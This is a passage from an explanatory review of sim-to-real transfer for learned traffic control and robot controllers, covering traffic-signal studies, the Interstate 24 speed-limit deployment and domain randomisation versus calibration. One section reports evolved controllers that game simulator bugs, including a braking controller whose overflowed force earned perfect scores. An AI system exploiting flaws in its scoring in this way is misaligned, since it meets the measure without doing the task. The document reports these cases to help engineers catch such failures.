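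2. Use data from the simulator to train an inverse model, which works backwards. Given the current state and a desired next state, it predicts which simulator action would lead from one to the other.
3. Continue training the policy in the simulator, but replace its actions. The forward model predicts what each action would do in the real system, the inverse model finds the simulator action that comes closest to that result, and the simulator carries out the substitute.

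If s is the traffic state, a the policy's action, f the forward model and h the inverse model, then:

Substitute action = h(s, f(s, a))

Suppose a policy chooses a 20-second green for a long queue. In the simulator, ten cars would get through, but recordings from the street show that only about seven do, so the forward model predicts seven. The inverse model estimates that seven cars need about 14 seconds in the simulator, and the simulator runs a 14-second green instead. In training, the policy's 20-second choice therefore clears seven cars, and the policy will tend to choose longer greens. On the street, the signal runs exactly the greens the policy chooses.

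A substitute can reproduce one effect but not another. In this example, the queue on the cross street grows for 14 seconds instead of 20. The match can be even less exact when a policy chooses which phase to run rather than how long to run it, because the substitute must then be a different phase.

The two models can also be wrong, and a bad substitute makes the simulator less realistic. Da and colleagues therefore estimate how uncertain the prediction is and use the substitute only when the uncertainty is below a moving threshold.

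*Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to networks in which each signal has its own policy. It gives each signal its own models, with the states and actions of nearby signals as inputs. A single forward model for the whole network would have too much to learn at once, and separate models without those inputs would not account for traffic arriving from neighbouring signals.

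The method chooses a substitute action for signal A on the assumption that signal B will take the action its own policy chose. If the method replaces B's action at the same moment, that assumption is false, and so is the one behind B's substitute. One solution is to alternate between signals. In a row of three, the method replaces actions at the two outer signals in one round of training and at the middle signal in the next. The other is to replace each signal's action with a low probability, such as one in three for three signals, which makes clashes less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

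The forward model also needs recordings from the conditions in which the policy will work, and a city may have few from snowy days. To make up for missing recordings, Da, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt to Transfer*, ask the language model GPT-4 to estimate acceleration, braking, emergency braking and start-up delay from the weather, the road type and the number of vehicles in a lane. The forward model takes these estimates as extra inputs. For a lane with 20 vehicles, GPT-4 estimated an acceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared in rain and 0.4 in snow.

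### What second-simulator tests of learned control can show

In all three studies, the "real" system is another simulator. The researchers train policies in CityFlow and test them in SUMO, usually after making SUMO's vehicles accelerate, brake and start more slowly. This makes the tests easy to run and repeat. The table shows average travel times in seconds, first in CityFlow and then in SUMO. In the rows for Turnau and colleagues, the corrected policies come from the random-replacement version of their method.

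| Test in SUMO | Training simulator | SUMO, no correction | SUMO, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da and colleagues, start-up delay of 0.5 seconds | 111 | 159 | 149 |
| Da and colleagues, start-up delay of 0.75 seconds | 111 | 177 | 163 |
| Turnau and colleagues, 3 signals, rain | 121 | 310 | 263 |
| Turnau and colleagues, 3 signals, snow | 121 | 473 | 456 |
| Turnau and colleagues, 16 signals, rain | 327 | 486 | 467 |
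| Turnau and colleagues, 16 signals, snow | 327 | 593 | 566 |

The correction closes between 5 and 25 percent of the gap between the two simulators. Some of the gap would remain under any controller, because slower vehicles take longer to make the same trip. These studies measure prediction error rather than regret. To measure regret, researchers could train a policy in the altered SUMO and see how much better it does there. They could also run a fixed-time plan in the same conditions for comparison. If travel time were 550 seconds under that plan and 473 under the uncorrected policy, a city would still be right to prefer the policy.

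Turnau and colleagues' comparison also favours the corrected policies. They picked the version of the uncorrected policy that did best in CityFlow, but for each corrected method they picked the version from each training run with the best travel time in SUMO, which stood in for the real world. This selection is another case of the optimiser's curse, and a city couldn't copy it without trying every version on its streets. It also means that a corrected policy can hardly look worse than the one it started from. With 16 signals, the single network-wide model gives exactly the same results as no correction in all six runs, presumably because no later version beat the starting policy.

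The altered settings may not resemble real weather either. In *Prompt to Transfer*, the SUMO vehicles accelerate at 0.75 metres per second squared in rain, compared with 2.6 by default. A car then takes 18 seconds to reach 30 miles per hour instead of 5, much slower than people normally accelerate in the rain. GPT-4's estimate of 0.6 is close to the researchers' setting, but neither number is a measurement. An exaggerated gap makes a good stress test, though it is a poor guide to how much performance a policy would lose on an ordinary wet day.

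### Policies in traffic they were not trained on

Two studies from 2026 keep the same simulator and change the traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one policy on a single demand pattern and another on three, both at an invented intersection in SUMO. They compared both policies with actuated control, whose timings they optimised in Synchro for each test pattern.

Both policies had 11 to 32 percent less delay than actuated control, depending on the movement, on the pattern they had both seen. Kwesiga and colleagues then tested them on the least similar pattern. The policy trained on one pattern did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left. The policy trained on three patterns still did better than actuated control for most movements. It had slightly more delay on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each, probably because its reward counts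 total delay and so gives small flows little weight.

This is reasonable evidence for training on varied traffic, but the comparison with actuated control was somewhat uneven because the policies were trained and tested in SUMO, while the actuated timings came from Synchro. In the Chicago studies, plans also did best in the model that produced them. Actuated settings tuned in SUMO might have narrowed the policies' 11 to 32 percent advantage.

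Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, used a Vissim model of five closely spaced intersections in Taoyuan, Taiwan. They trained policies on a busy hour with about 4,800 vehicles and also tested them on a late-evening hour with about 1,800. They trained some policies with the same turning percentages in every run and others with randomly varied percentages, a form of domain randomisation. The table gives average travel times in seconds for policies that observe their own intersection and its direct neighbours.

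| Control | Busy hour | Late evening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 383.9 | 129.2 |
| Max-pressure | 265.8 | 126.6 |
| Learned, constant turning percentages | 249.5 | 130.3 |
| Learned, varied turning percentages | 230.6 | 124.4 |

The policy trained with constant turning percentages beat both conventional methods in the busy hour but lost to both in the evening. Huang and colleagues think such policies memorise a schedule, for example switching after 15 seconds, instead of learning to respond to queues, which would make them work like fixed-time plans. Varying the turning percentages solved the problem here, but the advantage over fixed-time control still shrank from 40 percent in the busy hour to 4 percent in the evening. Applying the busy-hour saving to a full day's traffic would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit.

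Both studies change only the demand between training and testing. The simulated drivers follow the same rules in both, and the policies receive accurate vehicle counts. Kwesiga and colleagues list faulty data and sensor failures as conditions still to test.

### Scale models with real cameras and signal hardware

Researchers can test the equipment on a scale model without putting drivers at risk. *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes LibSignal++, a 14-by-14-foot miniature of a real urban road with cameras and actual traffic signal controllers. An indoor positioning system tracks each vehicle's actual position, so researchers can compare the true queue with the queue measured by the cameras. They can also disturb the sensors automatically and change the road layout by hand.

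This makes LibSignal++ well suited to studying the detector problem. If a policy works in SUMO but fails when a camera misses cars, researchers can find the failure on the model before trying the policy on a street. They can also repeat the same fault as often as they like, which is rarely possible in real traffic.

The model is much less informative about drivers, because miniature vehicles don't hesitate, change lanes in frustration or look for another route unless someone programs them to. It also leaves little room for a queue to spill back from one intersection to the next. At a scale of 1 to 24, for example, 14 feet represents about 340 feet of road. LibSignal++ is a testbed, and its description isn't yet evidence that any particular controller transfers.

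An earlier experiment on a miniature roundabout tested automated cars rather than signals. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites this work, by Jang and others. A policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5 percent compared with one trained without noise. Both policies came straight from simulation, so the result supports adding such noise during training.

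### Learned control at real intersections

The most detailed live signal trial here tested Traffic-R1, a language model with 3 billion parameters. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained it to match the decisions of human traffic experts in 3,000 situations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on a simulated grid of 16 intersections in CityFlow, with a reward based on queue length and waiting time. The model writes out its reasoning before choosing a phase, so engineers can check that reasoning.

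Zou and colleagues trained a controller on an artificial grid and tested it in the CityFlow simulator on road networks from Jinan and Hangzhou. They report average travel times 21 to 44 percent lower than under fixed-time control and 1 to 7 percent lower than under max-pressure control. Several older learned controllers trained on the same grid did worse than fixed-time control in at least one of the two cities.

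Those figures for the older controllers need an explanation before anyone relies on them. Zou and colleagues list travel times for five controllers in five traffic scenarios, once after training on the artificial grid and once after training on the test network. Both tables give times to hundredths of a second, yet in 24 of the 25 pairs the two times differ by a whole number of seconds, which would almost never happen if they came from separate simulation runs. For instance, one controller goes from 472.44 to 272.44, and another from 663.16 to 263.16.

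Zou and colleagues ran the live trial at ten intersections in the central commercial district of a large, unnamed Chinese city. Cameras and radar supplied the traffic data. For six weeks, the signals alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control, and the researchers recorded queues on weekdays from 4 p.m. to 7:30 p.m.

| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
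| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Staff hours per day | More than 2 | More than 0.5 | About −75% |

Alternating weeks is a stronger design than a single before-and-after comparison, but it gives at most 15 weekdays under each method. Zou and colleagues don't report how much the average queue varies from day to day. If it varies by 10 percent, the difference between the methods has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and a 9.3 percent reduction is unlikely to be chance. If it varies by 15 percent, the standard error is 5.5 points and the reduction could plausibly be chance. The change in the maximum queue is too small to be convincing in either case.

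The 9.3 percent does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because the simulations compare travel times with those under fixed-time control, while the trial compares queues with those under human operators. A direct test would require simulating the ten intersections under both manual control and Traffic-R1 before the trial.

Traffic-R1 also had much less control over the signals on the street than in CityFlow. Zou and colleagues say regulations and safety rules make direct online control infeasible. For routine traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows from 30 days of data, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan from the forecast, and staff at the traffic authority review and approve it. The model adjusts signals in real time only during incidents, under expert supervision. The trial therefore mostly tested a new way to write daily timing plans, and it provides little evidence on whether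 a policy that chooses a phase every few seconds would work on the street.

Two European projects have aimed at more direct control. In the German town of Lemgo, Arthur Müller and colleagues (2021) built a realistic simulation for training policies, with a signal-logic unit that enforces the safety rules of real signals. In Greater Manchester, the sensor company VivaCity worked with the regional transport authority on trials that let learned policies run live junctions. The Manchester trials show that a road authority may accept a learned policy. To find out what drivers gained, a city would need to compare the policy with well-maintained conventional control, as the better trials of adaptive systems did.

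### Variable speed limits on Interstate 24

The largest live system described here controls speed limits instead of signals. On 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, 67 overhead gantries display limits between 30 and 70 miles per hour to slow drivers before they reach the back of a jam. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a policy trained in simulation replaced a rule-based program on 8 March 2024. The policy selects a new limit for every gantry every 30 seconds.

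The researchers trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch, assuming that only 5 percent of drivers would obey the signs. All eight shared one policy, so the team could copy it to more gantries without retraining. They tested it on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 gantries, then connected it to live sensor data without letting it change the signs, and corrected the surrounding software until its behaviour was satisfactory.

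On the road, four rules limit what the policy can display:

- The limit may fall by no more than 10 miles per hour from one gantry to the next, so drivers can see 70, 60, 50 but never 70, 50, 30. The software removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one.
- The displayed limit must stay reasonably close to the actual speed of traffic.
- No gantry may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road.
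- A single high limit may not appear between two lower ones. If the policy chooses 30, 60, 50, the software changes the 60 to 50.

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy controls the signs up to 98 percent of the time without intervention. That figure excludes gantries with a legal maximum below 70 and covers the whole day, including quiet hours when the right answer is nearly always 70. In peak hours, when the decisions mattered most, the rules overrode the policy most often, leaving its choice unchanged 93 percent of the time westbound and 86.5 percent eastbound. The count also excludes choices that the software removed in advance.

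These rules protect drivers from some mistakes, but they also narrow what the policy can achieve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping limits close to actual speeds rules out more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves. The same trade-off applies to signals. Minimum greens and clearance times can prevent a dangerous change of lights, but an engineer would also need to set a maximum wait to rule out a legal sequence that leaves one street waiting for three minutes.

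The stage at which the rules are introduced also matters. On Interstate 24, the software that removes forbidden choices ran only in testing and operation, so the policy was trained without it. Kwesiga and colleagues instead built the rules of a real signal controller into training, so their policy could learn to plan around a minimum green. If such a rule is first applied on the street, a policy's usual sequence may no longer work.

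### Better warnings, but did traffic improve?

Zhang and colleagues checked the warnings using a network of 276 cameras that tracks individual vehicles along about four miles of the road. A warning counted as correct if a gantry showed 30 miles per hour before a driver met traffic slower than that. Over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned policy gave a correct warning in 88.6 percent of the cases that needed one, compared with 74.4 percent for the older program. False warnings made up 1.6 percent of the learned policy's warnings and 1.7 percent of the older program's. The learned policy reacted to unexpected jams in less than a minute on average, while the older program took 2.15 minutes.

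The comparison is well matched because both programs received the same sensor data at the same time, and the older one calculated limits without displaying them. This method works for warnings because researchers can check afterwards whether a sign would have been right. It wouldn't work for traffic signals, because researchers could log which phase an inactive program would have chosen but couldn't observe the queue that would have followed.

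A controller's own sensors can also overstate its accuracy. Judged by the roadside radar that feeds the policy, 98.0 percent of warnings were correct, almost 10 points more than the cameras showed. The radar data are averaged over time and across lanes, which smooths out short slowdowns. When the researchers replayed the policy with camera data as input, the share of correct warnings rose from 88.6 to 94.0 percent, so better sensor data could prevent nearly half of the missed warnings.

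The evidence on crashes is weaker. The speed-limit system started in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues compare crashes in the year before with crashes in the year after. They separate crashes that happened while the system was showing lowered limits from the rest. For the earlier year, they use old sensor data to work out when the system would have lowered the limits.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
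|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered limits | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Maximum limits | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

According to the abstract, the system reduced the crash rate by 26 percent. That number seems to combine the 14 percent fall with the 12 percent rise, on the assumption that crashes in slow traffic would otherwise have risen by 12 percent too. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6 percent, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5 percent. More encouragingly, secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption caused by an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

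None of these changes can be credited to reinforcement learning specifically, because the learned policy ran for only about three and a half months of the second year and the rule-based program ran for the rest. Zhang and colleagues call the crash figures preliminary and expect them to change.

The road trial also measured different benefits from the simulation. In simulation, the policy improved traffic flow and kept speed variation lower compared with the earlier control method. On the road, the researchers measured warnings, reaction times and crashes. Those are sensible measures of a warning system, but they don't show whether the simulator predicted traffic flow correctly.

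### Learning from recorded traffic

Another approach is to train on records from the field instead of in a traffic simulator. Many modern signals log every detector activation and change of phase. A learning program can search these logs for situations in which one action led to shorter queues than another. The records come from real drivers, detectors and weather, so the policy can't exploit a simulated driver's habits.

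A log contains only the actions the old controller took, which limits what the program can learn from it. If a side street never received more than 20 seconds of green, the program has to extrapolate to estimate the effect of 35 seconds. Choosing the best of many such estimates brings back the optimiser's curse, even without a simulator. Keeping the new policy close to the old actions reduces this risk but also limits the possible improvement.

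A program trained on logs can also misjudge actions that appear in them often. An actuated signal gives long greens when queues are long, so long greens and long delays appear together in the data. A program that ignores queue length might attribute the delay to the long greens. Avoiding this error requires comparing different greens given to similar queues, but a controller that always treats the same queue the same way provides few such comparisons. A city could create them by randomly varying some greens by a few seconds for several weeks.

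Grounded action transformation has a milder form of the same problem. Its forward model learns from field records, so its predictions are least reliable for states and actions that the records don't cover. When the simulator produces those situations, the correction may be wrong.

Training on recorded data has worked for controlling cars but would probably work less well for signals. A car that smooths traffic responds to the vehicles in front and has little effect on them, so researchers can replay a real recording of those vehicles and train the policy to drive behind them. At a signal, each green changes the queue for the next decision, so the recording stops being valid as soon as the policy departs from the old timings.

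According to Zhang and colleagues' 2024 account of the speed-limit project, Lichtlé and others used real-world trajectory data in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) to avoid the laborious calibration of a simulator, then ran their controller on real vehicles in freeway traffic. Lichtlé's team reported potential energy savings.

In November 2022, Jang and colleagues put learned controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24, in the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic. If four lanes each carry 1,850 vehicles an hour, 100 cars spread over an hour make up only 1.4 percent of the traffic. An effect on the whole road would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between days, so the most informative measurements would come from the traffic directly behind the controlled cars. The test is strong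 evidence that learned controllers can operate in real traffic, but not that they improve it.

### Are learned controllers hardly ever deployed?

Researchers often say that learned traffic control remains in the laboratory. Da and colleagues wrote in *Sim2Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* that research on learned signal control was limited to simulators. *The Real Deal* (2022) reviews the challenges of bringing such systems into real-world use. Zou and colleagues say field deployment "remains rare", citing poor transfer between cities, decisions that engineers can't interpret, and failures during unusual events.

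Learned traffic control is now used outside the simulator. The Interstate 24 system made about 34 million decisions in its first six months and was still running when Zhang and colleagues described it, on a road that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Published evidence of learned control at traffic signals is still rare. Traffic-R1 runs at ten intersections, mostly through plans that people approve the day before, while the adaptive system SCATS already controlled thousands of intersections in New South Wales in 2018.

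Some deployments may be unpublished, since companies and cities have little reason to write research papers about systems that work. Failed trials are probably even less likely to be published. The known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often learned controllers succeed on the street. Those projects had expert teams, extra sensors and strict limits on the policy, so a city that copied only the trained network would lack much of what made them possible.

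## Robot experiments with controllers evolved or trained in simulation

A robot can repeat a task from the same starting point dozens of times in a day, but a city has only one Tuesday morning rush hour a week. Roboticists can therefore produce controllers in several versions of a simulator, test them all on the same robot and see which version produced the best one. They call the difference between the simulator and the real system the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this from the performance gap, the difference between a controller's score in the simulator and its score on the robot. Every simulator has some reality gap, but the performance gap can still be small if the controller doesn't depend on what the simulator gets wrong.

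### Controllers that exploit simulator bugs

Evolutionary searches sometimes produce controllers that depend entirely on a simulator's mistakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this. Karl Sims, for example, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in work published in 1994. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough for ordinary movement but built up errors when body parts moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly and gained so much energy from these errors that they shot through the water. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

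Nick Cheney and others had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which made its errors larger for those robots. The search produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. When the simulator pushed the cells back out, it added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor.

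In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some candidates applied a force so large that its value overflowed to zero in the computer's memory. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave perfect scores to controllers that would have been among the worst possible.

Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. A timing plan that exploits a simulator may be much harder to spot. If it relied on simulated drivers spreading evenly across lanes, for example, it might show a believable 8 percent saving and look normal in the animation.

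Researchers usually repaired the bug and ran the search again, and Sims's creatures eventually evolved realistic ways to move. But one repair may not be enough. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled that out, the next result broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. These stories don't show how often such failures happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions.

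### Too little noise and too much

In the early 1990s, some roboticists doubted that simulation could produce working controllers. Rodney Brooks thought programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether the right amount of random variation in the simulator would help controllers work on real robots.

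The researchers used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors responded, including how much the responses varied, and fitted a simulator to the results. A genetic algorithm then evolved small neural networks to drive around without hitting obstacles or to drive towards a lamp. For each task, the researchers did five runs with no noise in the simulator, five with the noise they had measured and five with double that amount.

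Each run consisted of 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials each and took up to an hour on a workstation. On the robot itself, the trials alone would have taken 11 hours per run. The researchers then loaded the evolved networks onto the Khepera and gave each one a mark out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, and a second mark for how well it behaved in the simulator. The table shows the average marks.

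| Simulated noise | Match, obstacles | Match, lamp | Quality in simulator, obstacles | Quality in simulator, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Over both tasks, the match averages 7.9 with measured noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double noise. With ten controllers at each level, the average for measured noise is about 3 standard errors above that for no noise and 2.5 above that for double noise, so the differences are unlikely to be due to luck. A bigger concern is that the researchers scored the behaviour by eye.

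One controller shows why the noise level mattered. It evolved without noise and circled the arena in simulation by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never made exactly the same turn twice, so it couldn't keep to the circuit. The controller's network also didn't respond to input from one side, and the robot hit things.

Too much noise in the simulator caused the opposite problem, because a controller could come to depend on it. One of the lamp-seeking networks used a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors caught too little light to drive both wheels at once. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally raised both readings enough to move the robot forward. This happened much less often on the real Khepera, which jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

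A coordinated timing plan can be brittle in the same way as the 90-degree turner. If simulated drivers all take about 30 seconds between two signals, the search can set the second green to start exactly when the first driver arrives and end just after the last. Real travel times vary more, as Park and Lee's test trips on Route 50 suggested. But an engineer who doubles the simulated variation to be safe may get a plan that wastes green time on late drivers, who are rare.

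Jakobi and colleagues wrote that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots. They expected their method to become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

### Searching for controllers that transfer

Adding noise treats all controllers alike, but a simulator usually misjudges some much more than others. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a "transferability approach" that makes the search aware of the simulator's limits. It works roughly as follows:

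1. Take a few controllers from the search, run them on the robot and record how far their behaviour differs from the simulation.
2. Use those trials to fit a statistical model that predicts the difference for controllers the robot hasn't tried.
3. Continue the search with two goals, a high simulated score and a small predicted difference, and add another robot trial from time to time to improve the predictions.

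The search needs both goals because optimizing only for the second could result in a robot that stands still, which is easy to simulate correctly.

In an invented example, a researcher has four gaits for a walking robot and tests two of them, A and D, on the robot itself. Gait A always keeps at least one foot on the ground and covers 60 centimetres in the simulator and 58 on the robot. Gait D keeps all the robot's feet off the ground 30 percent of the time and covers 125 centimetres in the simulator but only 63 on the robot. The simulator's errors are 2 and 62 centimetres, so a straight line between them adds 2 centimetres of error for each percentage point of time in the air. Distances in the table are in centimetres.

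| Gait | Time in the air | Simulated distance | Error | Simulated distance minus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60 | 2 (measured) | 58 |
| B | 10% | 95 | 22 (predicted) | 73 |
| C | 20% | 90 | 42 (predicted) | 48 |
| D | 30% | 125 | 62 (measured) | 63 |

The search discards gait C because B goes farther in the simulator and has a smaller predicted error. It keeps A, B and D because none of them beats another on both goals. The researcher would probably try B next, whereas a search on simulated distance alone would have picked D. If B covers about 73 centimetres, it is the best gait so far. If it does much worse, the straight line was wrong, and the new trial helps correct it.

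Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the approach on a four-legged walking robot with eight joints and on a small wheeled robot. In both cases, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well.

Roboticists can also check whether a simulator is good at comparing controllers. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure that calculates the correlation between several controllers' simulated and real scores. A value near 1 means that improvements in the simulator tend to appear on the robot.

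For the two invented traffic simulators from the beginning, the correlation with the street is exactly 1 for X and 0.90 for Y, although X's errors are much larger. Y ranks the two new plans in the wrong order, and its correlation is still high mostly because the old plan is clearly worse than both.

### One accurate simulator or many varied ones

Domain randomisation trains a controller in many versions of the simulator, each with different random values for quantities such as mass, friction, motor strength and sensor delay. Researchers hope that a controller that copes with all of them will also cope with reality. Calibration, which roboticists call system identification, instead aims for a single accurate simulator.

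The earlier example of two approaches sharing a 100-second cycle shows the difference. Suppose one approach has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, and the engineer doesn't know whether the other's is 1,800 or 1,650. The table gives the average delay in seconds per vehicle for both values and for a third, implausibly low value of 1,500.

| Green for the known / uncertain approach | If 1,800 | If 1,650 | If 1,500 | Average of first two | Average of all three |
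|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 59.1 | 40.3 | 46.6 |
| 49 / 51 | 36.7 | 43.2 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| 48 / 52 | 37.4 | 42.9 | 55.0 | 40.1 | 45.1 |
| 47 / 53 | 38.6 | 43.2 | 54.0 | 40.9 | 45.3 |

A search that treats 1,800 and 1,650 as equally likely chooses 49/51. This is never the best split, but it is at most 0.3 seconds worse than the best one, while the even split could be 1.3 seconds worse. If the engineer measures the saturation flow, the search can pick the best split.

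Including 1,500 makes the result worse for the two realistic cases combined, because delay at that value is high enough to dominate the average and move the search to 48/52. If the approach reaches 1,800, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.9 seconds. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, warns more generally that randomising over implausible values can make a controller too cautious even on the normal robot. It recommends identifying the important quantities as accurately as practical, then randomising over the remaining uncertainty.

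### Measurement against randomisation

In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared the two approaches on a motor-driven pendulum. A second simulation stood in for the real pendulum, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess for both was 1.0. Rizvi and Tomar used between 0 and 50 test runs to estimate the mass and length, then trained policies either at the estimate or across ranges extending up to 50 percent on each side of it.

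Scores on this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. Policies trained on the initial guess averaged −771. Randomising over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, only improved this to −749. Five test runs improved the score to about −420, ten to −344 and fifty to −337. Once any measurements were available, policies trained at the estimate scored better than those trained across a band around it, and using the widest band lowered the score by at least 165 points.

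Even after 50 runs, the errors in the estimated mass and length were on average more than half as large as those of the initial guess. The policies worked almost as well after 10 runs as after 50, so training a good policy apparently didn't require very accurate simulator parameters.

This setting favours measurement because the hidden pendulum obeys the same equations as the training simulator. Only two numbers are unknown, and the simulator leaves out no mechanism. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more valuable when the simulator does leave something out, such as friction or delay. Randomisation also helped when the initial guess was further off and no measurements were available.

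Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on real robots in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*. They used a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying an extra 4.7 kilograms, about a third of its weight, and a humanoid Unitree G1. They recorded the robots' movements, replayed the same commands in the simulator, and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust mass, balance and motor strength until the simulated movements matched the recorded ones. They then chose new commands for the Go2 that would reveal as much as possible about these quantities, and calibrated again.

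The table shows the error on each task relative to that of a policy trained on the manufacturer-style standard model with ordinary randomisation, so lower is better.

| Task on the real robot | Standard model | Wide randomisation | Calibrated | Calibrated with chosen commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow a set velocity | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
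| Follow a set tilt | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Follow a set velocity (humanoid) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.87 | Not tested |

Wide randomisation made performance worse on four of the five tasks, and much worse on the forward jump. It helped with tilting, where the first stage of calibration brought almost no improvement. Sobanbabu and colleagues think the first set of movements hadn't tilted the robot enough to reveal the relevant quantities, and that the chosen commands fixed this. Both calibrated versions kept the ordinary amount of randomisation, so the experiment supports combining the two methods rather than dropping randomisation.

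The result also covers only one wide range of randomisation, and a different range might have done better. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compares three ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow randomisation, 0.27 with wide and 0.20 with a setting in between. For a small quadcopter, *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) recommends varying mass, inertia and motor properties by 10 to 20 percent.

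Controllers trained without randomisation can fail badly on a machine that is hard to balance. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation or sensor noise survived 95 percent of runs in one simulated test, compared with 91 percent for a policy trained with both, although the first policy's test was also free of disturbances. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation or noise shook violently and fell at once.

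### What a city can borrow

Roboticists choose a remedy based on what the simulator gets wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the reality gap into four parts, and each has a counterpart in traffic-signal control.

| Gap | On a robot | At a traffic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Wrong parameters or a missing mechanism | Simulated drivers start without delay, or queues take up no road space |
| Observation | A depth camera fails on shiny surfaces | A camera counts only the first ten cars in a queue |
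| Distribution | Training leaves out objects the robot will meet | Training covers the rush hour but not the late evening |
| Objective | The simulator counts a part as fitted when it would fall out | The score omits vehicles still waiting when the run ends |

Randomising driver behaviour helps only with the first gap, and only if the simulator includes the relevant mechanism. It wouldn't correct a bad score, but it is easy for a city to adopt because all the extra work happens on a computer. Scoring every plan under five plausible sets of driver parameters would have increased the Chicago search from 625 runs to 3,125, which would have taken up to 40 hours on the computer of the time. Checking only the final plan under the five sets would take far fewer runs, but by then the search may already have fitted the plan to the quirks of one set.

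A city could also copy the idea of choosing informative commands. It could run a longer cycle on a few monitored mornings to produce the long queues that a survey under the old plan may miss. The engineer could then calibrate the model to those queues. The city would have to accept some extra delay on those mornings and be ready to switch back to the old plan.

The transferability approach tests a few candidates on the real system, and on the street those tests would only need to find plans that the simulator badly misjudges. With 12 survey runs a day and the same assumptions about variation as in the earlier calculation, two days of testing give a plan's average travel time with a standard error of about 3.7 percent. That is enough to detect a forecast error of roughly 10 percent or more, and testing ten plans would take four working weeks. Detecting a 5 percent difference between two plans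 took about 18 days under each in the earlier calculation, so ten plans would need 180 working days. An engineer might learn from the shorter tests, for example, that the forecasts fail whenever queues fill most of a block, and steer the search away from plans that produce such queues. The remaining plans might still be too similar for the street tests to rank.

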